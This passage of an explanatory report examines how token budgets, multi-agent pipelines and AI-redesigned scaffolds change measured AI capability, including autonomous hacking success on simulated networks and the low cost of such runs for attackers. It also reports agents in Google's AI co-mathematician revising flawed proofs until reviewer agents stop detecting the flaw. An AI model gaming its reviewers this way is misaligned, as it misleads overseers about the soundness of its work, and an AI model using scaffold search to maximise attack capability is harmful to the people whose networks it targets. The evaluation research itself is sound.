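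The best strategy can therefore be a few fairly long runs. On one packing problem, three sessions sharing 100 million tokens beat a single long session by 264 points and ten short sessions by 355. These margins mean the three sessions would produce the better result about 82% and 88% of the time, respectively. Liu and colleagues also compared agents with past contestants on a programming problem that rewards gradual improvement. The agents levelled off within their multi-day runs, while the best human contestants kept improving and overtook them. The researchers attribute this to people learning about a problem as they work on it.

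### Longer tasks need larger budgets

AISI also measures how the token budget affects time horizons, using an 80% success rate for hacking exercises. In July 2026, the best models had a horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. Another recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

The budget clearly has a large effect, but the 14-hour figure is uncertain, and the actual horizon could be well above or below it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that the longest task in the suite would take an expert 12 hours and that only six tasks would take eight hours or more. It also reports that without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the 14 hours comes from extending a fitted curve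 beyond the data.

The token budget also affects the apparent speed of progress. Among models released over the past year, the trend in the best time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models gain more from a large budget. The horizon doubled every 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and every 67 to 91 days at the smaller one, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. These figures shouldn't be compared with AISI's earlier doubling time of 4.7 months, which covers models going back to late 2024. The steeper trend relies on the newest models' horizons at 50 million tokens, which are the hardest to measure.

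A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI compared the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any agent used to solve it, across 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 hacking exercises. It found a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, meaning that multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor multiplies the other by a fixed factor. Its rule of thumb is that a one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions.

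The examples fit better if human time grows as the 0.7 to 1.0 power of tokens than if tokens grow as that power of human time. If tokens grew as that power of human time, an hour-long task would need only 18 to 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, but the ratio in the examples is about a thousand. If human time grows as the 0.7 power of tokens, the ratio is about 350, and an agent with 20 times as many tokens can handle tasks about 8 times as long. That is close to the sixfold and sevenfold increases in time horizon that AISI measured.

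Individual tasks vary a lot around the trend, and AISI has tested it only on software and hacking. The trend is also an average over tasks that some agent eventually solved, so an evaluator can't use it to determine whether an agent that failed a particular task would succeed with a larger budget.

### Results on simulated networks

The longest tasks in AISI's hacking research take place on *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have recorded no completions. In tests reported in May 2026, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens, a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. Mythos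 Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI wrote that performance would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found this pattern for three of the five models they analysed on The Last Ones. The other two levelled off, probably because Claude Sonnet 4.5 got stuck early in the attack and Mythos Preview had already completed most of it.

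An attacker can easily choose among attempts, because they can see whether each one worked. At GPT-5.5's success rate of 30%, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed 83% of the time. But AISI's networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to them. On a real network, a failed attempt might alert the defenders and make the next one harder.

### Why METR saw almost no change

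AISI found large gains, but METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that raising Claude Code's token limit from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the preliminary time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5. METR tried the higher limit because the results had not clearly levelled off at 8 million tokens.

The choice of model can't fully explain the difference, because all ten models in AISI's hacking exercises, including Opus 4.5, were still improving near 50 million tokens. But AISI saw its largest gains with later models, so METR might find a larger effect if it repeated the test today.

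The starting token budget probably matters more. AISI's 25% gain on software came from raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens, whereas METR started at 8 million. McFadyen and colleagues found only small gains on TerminalBench beyond 7.3 million and on SWE-bench Pro beyond 16 million. The two groups therefore broadly agree about software tasks of this kind, but on the hacking exercises, where AISI started at 2.5 million tokens, the curves kept rising much further.

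The rules of the tests also differed. AISI told its agents whether they had solved a hacking exercise and let them continue if they hadn't. Extra tokens can't help an agent that stops early, as Opus 4.5 did in METR's test when it submitted a solution it had judged to be poor. METR's suite also had too few suitably hard tasks, which could have hidden a moderate improvement.

METR's result doesn't extend to much longer software projects. AISI reports that a recent model used up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode, an Epoch AI benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. The model made progress that earlier models couldn't, on work that would take an engineer weeks.

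### Who can afford the extra computation

In AISI's March experiments, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At $10 per attempt and a 5% success rate, a success costs about $200 on average. Almost any criminal group and many individuals could afford that. At the rate of AISI's most expensive runs, a billion tokens would cost about $1,200, far less than several weeks of an engineer's time.

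Evaluators pay more because they have to repeat the test on many tasks. At AISI's average cost per run, five runs on each of 71 hacking exercises would cost about $3,550 per model. A government institute or a large developer can easily afford this, so cost alone is a weak reason for stopping at 2.5 million tokens. AISI keeps that cap in its long-running trend so that old and new results are comparable.

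A larger budget isn't always better value. Irregular recommends tracking the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This is high at very small budgets, where almost nothing works. It falls as the budget grows, then eventually rises again as agents use tokens on runs that have already gone wrong. An ordinary user would stop near the budget with the lowest cost per success. That budget is a poor guide to the worst case, because an attacker who needs only one success against a valuable target might spend much more.

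Falling prices gradually make larger token budgets affordable. If each doubling of the token budget adds the same number of points, each halving of the price per token gives every user that gain for the same money. AISI illustrates the possible scale with a model that goes from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, or about 5 points per doubling. The tenfold yearly fall in prices that Gundlach and colleagues cite partly reflects switching to newer models, so the price of running any one model probably falls more slowly.

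## Pipelines of several agents or several models

*Orchestration* means dividing work among several instances of the same model or of different models, and combining their outputs. These instances can build on or check each other's work, unlike instances that attempt a task separately.

A team can consist of copies of one model, as in METR's Triframe. Its score is still B(M, H, b), because the copies share the same weights and the scaffold starts them. A pipeline of different models can draw on strengths that one of them lacks. Many published comparisons change both the number of instances and the mix of models, so it is hard to tell which change caused a gain. Orchestration tends to use far more computation than a single run, so a fair test has to give the single model the same budget.

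### Five ways to combine models

Suppose an analyst asks an AI system whether a company can afford to buy a rival.

**Routing** sends the question to whichever model seems best suited to it and returns that model's answer. No other model receives the question, so nothing corrects a bad choice by the router. The possible benefit depends on how much the models' strengths differ. *Agent-as-a-Router* (2026) compared eight models on nine kinds of coding task, and five of the models led on at least one kind. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average but scored only 25.4% on algorithm design, where GLM-5 scored 47.2%.

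A system can also send each step of a task to a different model. Suppose one model finds the right accounts 90% of the time but gets the calculations right only 10% of the time, and another has the opposite strengths. Either model alone completes both steps 9% of the time. Sending each step to the stronger model raises that to 81%, though few real pairs of models differ this much.

In **division into subtasks**, a model instance called the orchestrator splits the question into parts. One worker might examine the buyer's accounts, another the rival's debts and a third the competition rules. The orchestrator then combines their reports into an answer. A worker's mistake reaches the analyst unless the orchestrator detects it. A bad split does more damage, because it can omit part of the question without any worker detecting the omission.

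**Voting** gives every model the same question and returns the most common answer. As with repeated attempts by one model, it works poorly if many answers share a mistake. It also needs answers that can match exactly, such as a number or "yes".

**Debate** also starts with each model answering separately. In later rounds each model reads the others' answers and keeps or revises its own, and the system often takes a vote at the end. Reading a good argument can lead a model to fix a mistake, but a model can also give up a correct answer for a persuasive wrong one.

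**A judge** reads several candidate answers and either picks one or merges them into a new one. It can keep a right answer that only one candidate contains, but it can also discard one that most of them contain. It may also make the same mistakes as the candidates.

Developers can combine these designs. The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes a system with two versions. One picks a single model for each query to save time, and the other composes a workflow of several agents.

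### When voting helps

Suppose five voters are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is right when at least three of them are, which has probability

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

(The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which voters are right.) If the five always err on the same questions, the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single voter. If they all give the same answer on half the questions and answer independently on the rest, the majority is right 77% of the time.

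Even when voters are independent, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best voter alone if that voter is much better than the others. If one of the five is replaced with a model that is right 90% of the time, the majority is right 89% of the time, because the four weaker models outvote the best model's correct answers slightly more often than its wrong ones.

The errors of real models are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models and found that pairs of models often choose the same wrong option, especially when both are accurate. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. With four options per question, chance agreement would be about a third. Some of the agreement among accurate models may come from mistakes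 in the answer keys, because models that gave the same correct answer would both be marked wrong.

A vote among many models can score lower than the best single model on professional questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. This doesn't establish the paper's claim that the group collectively "knows" the answer, because if the questions had four options, 15 models guessing at random would include a right answer 98.7% of the time.

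On medical questions, *From Small to Large* (2026) found that a vote of twelve models scored 88.0% and the best single model 88.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The vote cost 10.2 times as much. The best committee of four reached 89.4% at 3.1 times the price, but finding it meant scoring every possible committee against the correct answers, which a user can't do in advance.

When several models vote on an answer, choosing them for low correlation with each other as well as accuracy reduces errors slightly. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) tested this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Four models chosen this way had an error rate of 14.4%, compared with 15.0% for the four most accurate models.

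### Errors in long chains of steps

Voting applies to a single answer, but most agent tasks consist of many steps that depend on each other. If each of 20 steps succeeds 95% of the time and any failure ruins the result, the task succeeds 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. A checker that halves each step's error rate raises this to 0.975²⁰ ≈ 60%. Reaching 90% would require each step to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

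A checker that is a copy of the worker's model may well miss the same errors. A worker can also satisfy the checker without fixing the problem. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes this in a Google system where reviewer agents must approve every report. An agent that can't repair a flawed proof sometimes revises it until the reviewers no longer detect the flaw. The researchers call this false consensus and say it is relatively rare. At other times the agents never agree, and the reasoning gets worse with each round of revision.

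### Divisible and sequential tasks

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison of agent teams in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, though one model was missing from two of them. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team, which gives 260 combinations of model, benchmark and setup. The main experiment used teams made up of copies of one model and kept the prompts and tools the same.

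In an independent team, the agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs without checking them. In a centralized team, an orchestrator assigns the work and reviews it. In a decentralized team, the agents debate with each other. A hybrid team has an orchestrator, and its workers also message each other directly. The table shows average scores in per cent for a single agent and two of the teams. Some of the independent team's scores are calculated from the relative changes the paper reports.

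| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent team | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 35 | 55 | 63 |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 63 | 56 | 62 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32 | 21 | 32 |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 57 | 17 | 28 |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixing) | 52 | 44 | 51 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34 | 35 | 28 |

On Finance Agent, the centralized team scores 80.8% higher than the single agent in relative terms. The questions divide naturally into separate tasks, so one agent can read the news about a merger while another searches company filings and a third looks at the effect on operations.

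On PlanCraft, the independent team scored 70% lower than the single agent, and every other kind of team also did worse. To make a wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the item. A centralized team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent's work was necessary. Across all benchmarks and teams, the average change was −0.3%, but results varied too much for the average to predict the effect on any particular task well.

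Kim and colleagues say that they matched the total number of reasoning tokens between single agents and teams, at an average of 4,800 per attempt, but their efficiency figures don't fit this. A single agent achieved about three times as many successes per thousand tokens as a centralized team, yet their overall success rates were nearly identical (46.6% and 46.3%). The teams must therefore have used about three times as many tokens by that measure, perhaps because the matching left out some of the messages between agents. If the teams did use more tokens, their losses on PlanCraft are even more striking, and the extra computation may explain part of their gain on Finance Agent.

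A budget of 4,800 tokens is also tiny compared with the millions that AISI gives its agents. A team that splits so few tokens among its members can use up many of them on messages before doing the task. The losses might shrink with a larger budget, but a team would still gain nothing from splitting a task whose steps must be done in order.

The paper reports that independent teams amplify errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralized teams by a factor of 4.4. These are estimates of the extra work caused by coordination failures. By the paper's count of failed tasks, errors rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3.

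Kim and colleagues also conclude that extra agents bring little or no benefit once a single agent scores above about 45%. The evidence for this threshold is weaker than they suggest. The direct test is the interaction between the single agent's score and the number of agents, which they downgrade to a "directional" pattern once they allow for having only six benchmarks. The single agent's score by itself remains significant, but this mostly shows that tasks easy for one agent are also easy for teams. There are also exceptions on both sides of the threshold. A decentralized team raised the Workbench score from 63% to 66%, and a centralized team lowered the Terminal-Bench score from 34% to 28%. Whether a task can be divided seems to predict the benefit of extra agents better than a single agent's score does.

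Adding more agents doesn't keep improving results either. When Kim and colleagues varied team size, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and worse with nine. In software projects, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams of about eight agents used the fewest tokens per agent, although that measures efficiency, not software quality.

### Mixing models or resampling the best one

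Early results made mixing different models look promising. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) arranged six open models in layers. Every model in a layer answered the request after reading the previous layer's answers, and a final model merged the results. The system scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses an AI judge to compare answers to everyday requests. That was higher than GPT-4o's score and well above the 51.3% scored by WizardLM 8x22B, a strong open model at the time.

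But the system also generated many answers per request, and this alone might have produced the gain. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) tested that possibility by replacing the mixed answers with repeated answers from one strong model. This version, called Self-MoA, did better than the mixture on many popular benchmarks, particularly where the mixed models differed a lot in quality. A weaker model adds variety but lowers the average quality of the answers the final model merges. The paper also identifies conditions in which mixing can help, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from mixing models of similar strength.

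Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on BrowseComp-Plus. Centralized mixed teams scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model. Decentralized mixed teams scored 2 points higher, which the researchers attribute largely to the stronger member. Anthropic's models were an exception among the centralized teams. A weak orchestrator with strong workers scored 42%, while an all-strong team scored 32%. In all three companies' centralized teams, strong workers mattered more than a strong orchestrator.

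### The AI co-mathematician

In May 2026, Google's AI co-mathematician set a record on the original version of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It solved 23 of 48 (48%), including three that no previously tested system had solved. A coordinating agent divides each problem among parallel workstreams, which can search the literature, write code, attempt proofs and send drafts to reviewers. Epoch AI ran the test without letting the developers see the problems.

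Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model behind most of the agents, had scored 19%. Zheng and colleagues attribute the increase to the parallel workstreams, the reviews and the tools. However, the comparison doesn't hold compute equal, because Epoch AI's usual scaffold caps tokens, whereas the co-mathematician had no cap and could work on a problem for 48 hours. Given the gain of about 12 points that McFadyen and colleagues measured on a few FrontierMath problems, the larger budget alone could explain a good part of the 29-point gap.

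Gemini 3.1 Pro may also be the wrong baseline, because the co-mathematician can call Gemini Deep Think, a separate Google system for harder reasoning, to write proofs. On an internal set of 100 problems, the co-mathematician did better than a single call to either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Deep Think, but it also had much more computation. The results are good evidence that the complete system could solve problems that its main model didn't solve in a standard test. They don't establish that orchestration would beat the same model, or Deep Think, given the same amount of computation.

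### Johan Land's ARC-AGI-2 system

ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, is a set of puzzles. In each one, the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and has two guesses at applying it to a new grid. In February 2026 ARC Prize confirmed a score of 72.9% for a system by Johan Land, an independent researcher. GPT-5.2, the system's main model, had scored 52.9% by itself at its highest reasoning setting.

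*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that generates up to 29 candidate answers per puzzle. GPT-5.2 produces 21, Gemini 3 seven and Claude Opus 4.5 one. Some candidates come from reasoning over text, some from reasoning over images and some from a program the model writes. Three GPT-5.2 judges then read the reasoning behind all the candidates together and propose two answers each. In one puzzle, 12 candidates gave the same wrong answer and 8 gave another, but the judges still picked the only correct candidate.

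The system cost $38.99 per puzzle, about 20 times as much as GPT-5.2's $1.90. Land attributes much of the cost to failed requests to the companies' servers. A run on the public puzzles cost $19.69 per puzzle and scored 76.1%. Even at that lower price, the same money would have paid for about ten runs of GPT-5.2. Land compares the system with GPT-5.2 Pro (54.2% at $15.72) and "Gemini 3 Pro" (54.0% at $30.57) and calls both standalone models, but the Gemini entry is another orchestrated system, built by the company Poetiq.

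Most of the system's lead over a single GPT-5.2 run probably came from generating many varied candidates. The public run contained 167 test grids, because some puzzles have more than one. At least one candidate was right on 144 of them, and the full system solved 128. Submitting the two most common answers for each grid would have solved 120, or 72%, so the judges added 8.

It is unknown how much the other two companies' models contributed. Land found Opus exceptional at text reasoning, but never ran the full system without it or with GPT-5.2 producing every candidate. Such comparisons were too expensive, at about $2,400 per complete run. In an informal test, three GPT-5.2 judges did better than one judge from each company.

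On one grid, all 29 candidates were wrong, and the judges assembled the right answer from correct parts of several of them. A single case is weak evidence of how often this happens, but testing models separately may not establish the limit of what they can do together.

### Trials closer to equal cost

An equal-cost trial would give the best single model the same total budget as the mixed pipeline. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) comes close to this for agent teams in general. It gave single agents and teams the same number of thinking tokens on questions that require facts from several documents. The single agent was best, or statistically tied for best, at every budget except 100 tokens, which is too few for any useful reasoning.

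*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) describes a control for debate experiments. Three agents debating for three rounds produce nine answers, so the control takes nine independent answers from a model and holds a vote. This separates the effect of reading other answers from the effect of generating more answers. The control uses the same number of answers as the debate but not the same number of tokens, because debaters also read what the others wrote.

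Several 2026 trials with small open models suggest that debate often wastes the variety gained by mixing models. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a mixed team of Qwen and Llama models scored 33.7% on GSM-Hard, a set of arithmetic problems, while a team of Qwen models alone scored 58.8%. On a set of hard general-knowledge questions, at least one member of the mixed team was right 74.7% of the time before the debate but only 65.0% afterwards. When the models instead corrected their own answers without seeing the others', the figure rose to 81.3%. On GSM-Hard, debate also used three times as many tokens as self-correction, so giving both methods the same number of tokens would probably not have made debate the better one. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) likewise found that debate among five different model families produced less varied ideas than voting among them.

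Other results on mixing models are less negative. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that most debates between different models scored between the worst and best debates between copies of one model, and a few beat the best. *PACE* (2026) reanalysed published results for a method that switches at random between GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B. In three of four debate designs, the mixture beat the better of the two models used alone in the same design. The original results didn't include compute, so it is unclear whether the mixture was worth the compute it used.

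The best direct evidence for mixing models comes from *Mixture-of-Models* (2026). It ran the same multi-round procedure twice, once with different models and once with the best of them filling every role. The mixed group did better, which the paper attributes to differences between the models. Repeating the procedure with the best model is a much better control than running that model once, but the two versions can still differ in cost, because models vary in price and in how much they write. One of the tests, the AIME 2025 mathematics exam, has only 30 problems, so each is worth over 3 percentage points.

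None of these trials compares a pipeline of leading models with its best member at the same total cost on long agent tasks. Mixed pipelines have a clearer advantage in cost. *AgentRouter* (2026) tested four existing routers that choose a model for each task or step. They cut the cost of using GPT-4o throughout by 31% to 53% and kept 94% to 98% of the quality. In *Dr. MAS* (2026), a team trained for search tasks did almost as well and cost 41.8% less when smaller models did the searching and answering and only the verifier stayed large. A user with a fixed budget could spend such savings on more attempts and so reach a higher score, even if mixing models doesn't improve each attempt.

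## Scaffolds designed by AI systems

People wrote most of the scaffolds described so far. They read records of failed runs, guessed at the causes and changed the code. Models can now do much of this work and can read far more records than an engineer. If they do it well, the best available scaffold for a model could improve within days of the model's evaluation.

### The search loop

Most automated methods repeat the same four steps:

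1. Run the current scaffold on a set of development tasks, and record the scores and full logs.
2. Have a model, the proposer, read these records and write one or more changed versions of the scaffold.
3. Run each new version on the same tasks.
4. Keep the version with the highest score and start again.

The weights never change, so only H changes in B(M, H, b). For example, if the logs show that the model often declares a task finished without testing its work, the proposer might add a required final check.

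The loop needs a score that a program can compute, a budget large enough to rerun the tasks for every candidate, and development tasks that resemble the ones that matter. It also works much better with detailed logs. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested this on text classification. When the proposer saw only the code and scores of earlier candidates, its median new scaffold reached 34.6% accuracy, compared with 50.0% when the proposer could also read the full logs.

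The loop overfits when it raises the score on the development tasks without making the scaffold better at other tasks. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways this happens. A new version may contain rules that fit only the development tasks, may have had a lucky run, or may have added steps and computation without improving the underlying method.

Luck alone can produce a large gain. Suppose 20 candidate scaffolds are equally good, and each has a 70% chance of solving any of 100 tasks. If each scaffold tries every task once, the best of the 20 will score about 78% on average. The effect is smaller on real benchmarks, where models solve some tasks every time and others never, but the effect grows with the number of candidates. The only way to tell such a gain from a real one is to run the chosen scaffold again, preferably on tasks not used in the search.

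### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaced the proof with a benchmark test. Its system started with one coding agent, which had a command line and a file editor, and ran for 80 rounds. In each round, an agent studied the logs of its own test runs, proposed a new feature and built it into its own code. The system kept every descendant that could still edit code, even those with poor scores, because a mediocre version sometimes leads to a much better one.

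With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model, the success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, with OpenAI's o3-mini solving the tasks and Claude rewriting the scaffold. The gains were smaller without the archive of old versions, or when the original agent did all the rewriting.

These gains are large partly because the researchers chose to start with a simple scaffold. They also measured the gains on the same benchmarks that guided the search, although the paper reports that the improvements carried over to other models and benchmarks.

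### Two searches on Terminal-Bench 2

Two prominent papers from 2026 ran the loop on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2. Neither held back any of these tasks for a final test.

Lee and colleagues used Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 as the proposer. A typical run of their method tests about 60 scaffolds and takes a few hours. The search started from two strong scaffolds, the better of which scored 74.7% with Opus 4.6, and produced one that scored 76.4%. Leaderboard entries include five attempts at each task, according to Guo and colleagues, so the difference is about 8 successes in 445 attempts. With the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, the score rose from 33.7% to 37.6%.

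Lee and colleagues say that the benchmark is too small and expensive to split, and that others also tune their scaffolds on it. They checked the new code for text copied from particular tasks, which can catch a memorised answer but not a scaffold that scored highest by luck.

The other experiments did use separate test problems. In one, the scaffold looked up solved mathematics problems for the model to learn from. The search for a scaffold used 250 problems, and the final test used 200 others. The chosen scaffold raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five models, four of which were not used in that search. It beat looking up problems with an ordinary keyword search by only 1.3 points.

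*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started with a scaffold that had only a command line. GPT-5.4 ran the tasks, analysed the failures and edited the scaffold. Over ten rounds, which took about 32 hours, GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 69.7% to 77.0%, compared with 71.9% in the Codex scaffold.

For each edit, the model predicted which tasks it would fix and which it might break. In the next round, the system checked these predictions and reversed edits that hadn't worked. About 34% of the predicted fixes came true, roughly five times the rate expected by chance. Only 12% of the predicted breakages occurred, and the model failed to foresee most of the tasks that its edits broke.

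Lin and colleagues tested the finished scaffold with models from three other companies, which gained 5.1 to 10.1 points. They take this as evidence that the scaffold contains general engineering experience. But these models attempted the same 89 tasks that had guided the search, and a scaffold fitted to those tasks would probably help any model on them. SWE-bench Verified provides better evidence because it played no part in the search. On that benchmark, the model solved only two more problems out of 500, raising its score from 75.2% to 75.6%, though it used 12% fewer tokens.

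The scaffold was also partly fitted to GPT-5.4's "high" reasoning level, which was used in the search. The gain was 7.3 points at that level but only 2.3 points at the levels on either side. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference partly to step and time limits that suited the "high" level.

The size of the gain depends on the baseline, as it does with scaffolds that people design. *DarwinX* (2026) reports that another automated search raised GPT-5.5 from 75.5% to 83.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the benchmark. The same model already scored 83.1% in Codex, so the search matched a publicly available product but did not clearly beat it.

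Newer models have raised scores on this benchmark more than any of these searches did. In figures that Guo and colleagues collected, replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.2 in the same scaffold raised the score from 35.2% to 54.0%.

### Repeating the search with separate test tasks

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, reran Lin and colleagues' method on Terminal-Bench 2.1. They used 45 tasks for the search, another 10 to choose which scaffold to keep, and the remaining 34 as the test. Averaged over three models, the success rate on the test tasks was 63.2% both before and after the search.

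This is a fairly weak test. With 34 tasks and two runs of each, a single success changes the score by about 1.5 points, so a gain of several points could have gone undetected. The search was also more limited than the original. It ran each task once per round instead of at least twice, had a budget of five rounds instead of ten, and left out a component that collects ideas from public coding agents.

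Wang and colleagues also argue that repeated attempts are a better use of the same computation. When the system could check answers against the benchmark's own tests, five attempts in the starting scaffold solved 82.0% of tasks. The redesigned scaffold solved 69.7% with one attempt, or 79.0% counting a success in any of the five attempts made during the search. The comparison is useful for someone with a fixed set of tasks and a reliable way to check the answers. It is less relevant to someone who expects to use the scaffold many times, because they would run the search only once but would have to make repeated attempts on every task.

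Xia and colleagues tried to reduce overfitting in the loop. Their system runs the unchanged scaffold several times to measure how much its score varies by chance, and uses that variation to judge new versions. It limits how many edits a version can combine, rejects code that refers to particular tasks, and accepts a version that costs more to run only if the gain is large enough. It also suggests that the proposer delete parts that no longer help.

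With Claude Opus 4.8, the resulting scaffolds did better on every benchmark outside the search. In the same trials, four earlier methods, including the two from Terminal-Bench 2, also raised scores on their development tasks. But little of that gain carried over to unfamiliar office benchmarks, where several of these methods scored below the starting scaffold. Xia and colleagues were testing their own method against rivals, so an independent replication would be valuable.

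The table compares gains on development tasks with gains elsewhere, in points on each benchmark's own scale.

| Search | Gain on development tasks | Gain on separate tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 7.3 (Terminal-Bench 2) | 0.4 (SWE-bench Verified) |
| Xia and colleagues, coding | 6.0 (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 1.8 (SWE-bench Verified) |
| Xia and colleagues, legal work | 1.1 | 2.3 (other legal tasks) |
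| Xia and colleagues, engineering | 4.9 | 4.3 (a different engineering benchmark) |

The two coding searches kept less than a third of their gains on a different coding benchmark. The legal and engineering results are more encouraging. However, one gain was larger on unseen legal tasks than on the development tasks, which suggests that differences of a point or two are mostly noise.

### A controlled study on unfamiliar games

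The largest test of transfer, *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026), used the public ARC-AGI-3 games to test nine combinations of model and reasoning setting, three times each. In each of the 27 trials, a model wrote a scaffold from a minimal starting point and used it to play five development games. The model then received its code, scores, costs and logs, revised the scaffold, played another round, and revised it again. Nobody gave the model hints or edited its code.

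Lehmann and Vahdati ran all 81 versions on the five development games and on 20 others that never influenced the design, for a total of 2,025 evaluations. The two revisions raised the average score by 8.42 points on the development games and by 2.80 points on the other 20. The 95% interval for the gain on those 20 games runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so the true average effect could be a small loss, zero or a useful gain. The study could reliably detect only average gains of about 6.5 points or more.

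The 5.62-point difference between the two gains is better established, with an interval from 1.78 to 9.77. The scaffolds did about equally well on both groups of games before the revisions, so the development games were not simply easier.

Results varied widely between trials. One revision of a scaffold for GPT-5.6 Sol fixed its handling of memory and action limits, and the score on the unseen games rose from 29 to 54. In another trial with the same model, the revisions cut the cost per game from $31 to $7, and the score fell from 44 to 22. Smaller changes in score are hard to interpret, because the scores from ten evaluations of one unchanged scaffold had a standard deviation of 4 points.

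The study always counted the second revision, even when it did worse on the development games than an earlier version, so the 2.80 points also don't measure the full search loop. The models never chose to leave a scaffold unchanged, and every revision added or removed at least 84 lines of code. When Lehmann and Vahdati instead picked the version that scored highest of the three on the development games, the average gain on the other games was 4.53 points, with an interval from 0.81 to 8.68. The number of trials that ended below their starting score fell from 12 to 5. This rule is closer to what a real search would do, but they thought of it after seeing the results, so it needs a new test. Two revisions is also far fewer than the dozens of versions that other searches try.

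The models' scaffolds were far from the best available. Claude Opus 5 averaged about 40% on the unseen games with scaffolds it had built and revised. That is close to its 40.7% in ARC Prize's official scaffold on all the public games, and far below the 100% it reached in scaffolds designed by people. *Evo-Bench* (2026) found that scaffolds GPT-5.6 Sol had improved beat manual designs on general tasks, but their planning stayed basic and their checker approved nearly everything.

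Wang and colleagues found large gains on ARC-AGI-3 when a model could rewrite its scaffold during play, but its changes to the scaffold were specific to the game in progress.

### How long a test result stays current

Automated search can quickly and cheaply improve a simple scaffold on a familiar type of task. Lin and colleagues' search took less than a day and a half, and Lehmann and Vahdati estimate that another round of revision and testing would cost about $5,200 for all 27 scaffolds, or under $200 each. The improved scaffold is much less certain to do better on a new type of task.

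A score from a bare scaffold can therefore become outdated within days, because anyone with access to the model and a set of similar tasks can search for a better scaffold. A score from a strong scaffold should last longer. On Terminal-Bench, Lee and colleagues' search improved strong starting scaffolds by about 2 to 4 points, and the *DarwinX* search roughly matched an existing product.

A program can check whether an attack on a practice network succeeded, so someone who wants a better hacking scaffold can run the design loop thousands of times. The loop is much harder to run for work that takes weeks to score or requires a laboratory. A scaffold's poor transfer to new tasks offers little protection against an attacker who can practise on a close copy of the target.

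A newer model can also redesign the scaffold of an older one. Lee and colleagues believe their method became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents had improved enough to act as the proposer. An evaluator can now search for better scaffolds before publishing a score, but only with the proposers available at the time.

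## Estimating the highest capability a model could reach

The highest capability a model could reach without retraining is the maximum of B(M, H, b) with M fixed, over every scaffold H and budget b that someone might realistically use. Evaluators can't calculate this maximum because they can't list every possible scaffold. They can only test some good setups, and the best score they find is a lower bound. They can try to bring this bound close to the true maximum, then add an allowance for setups they missed and for those that other people may invent later.

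### Searching for the best setup

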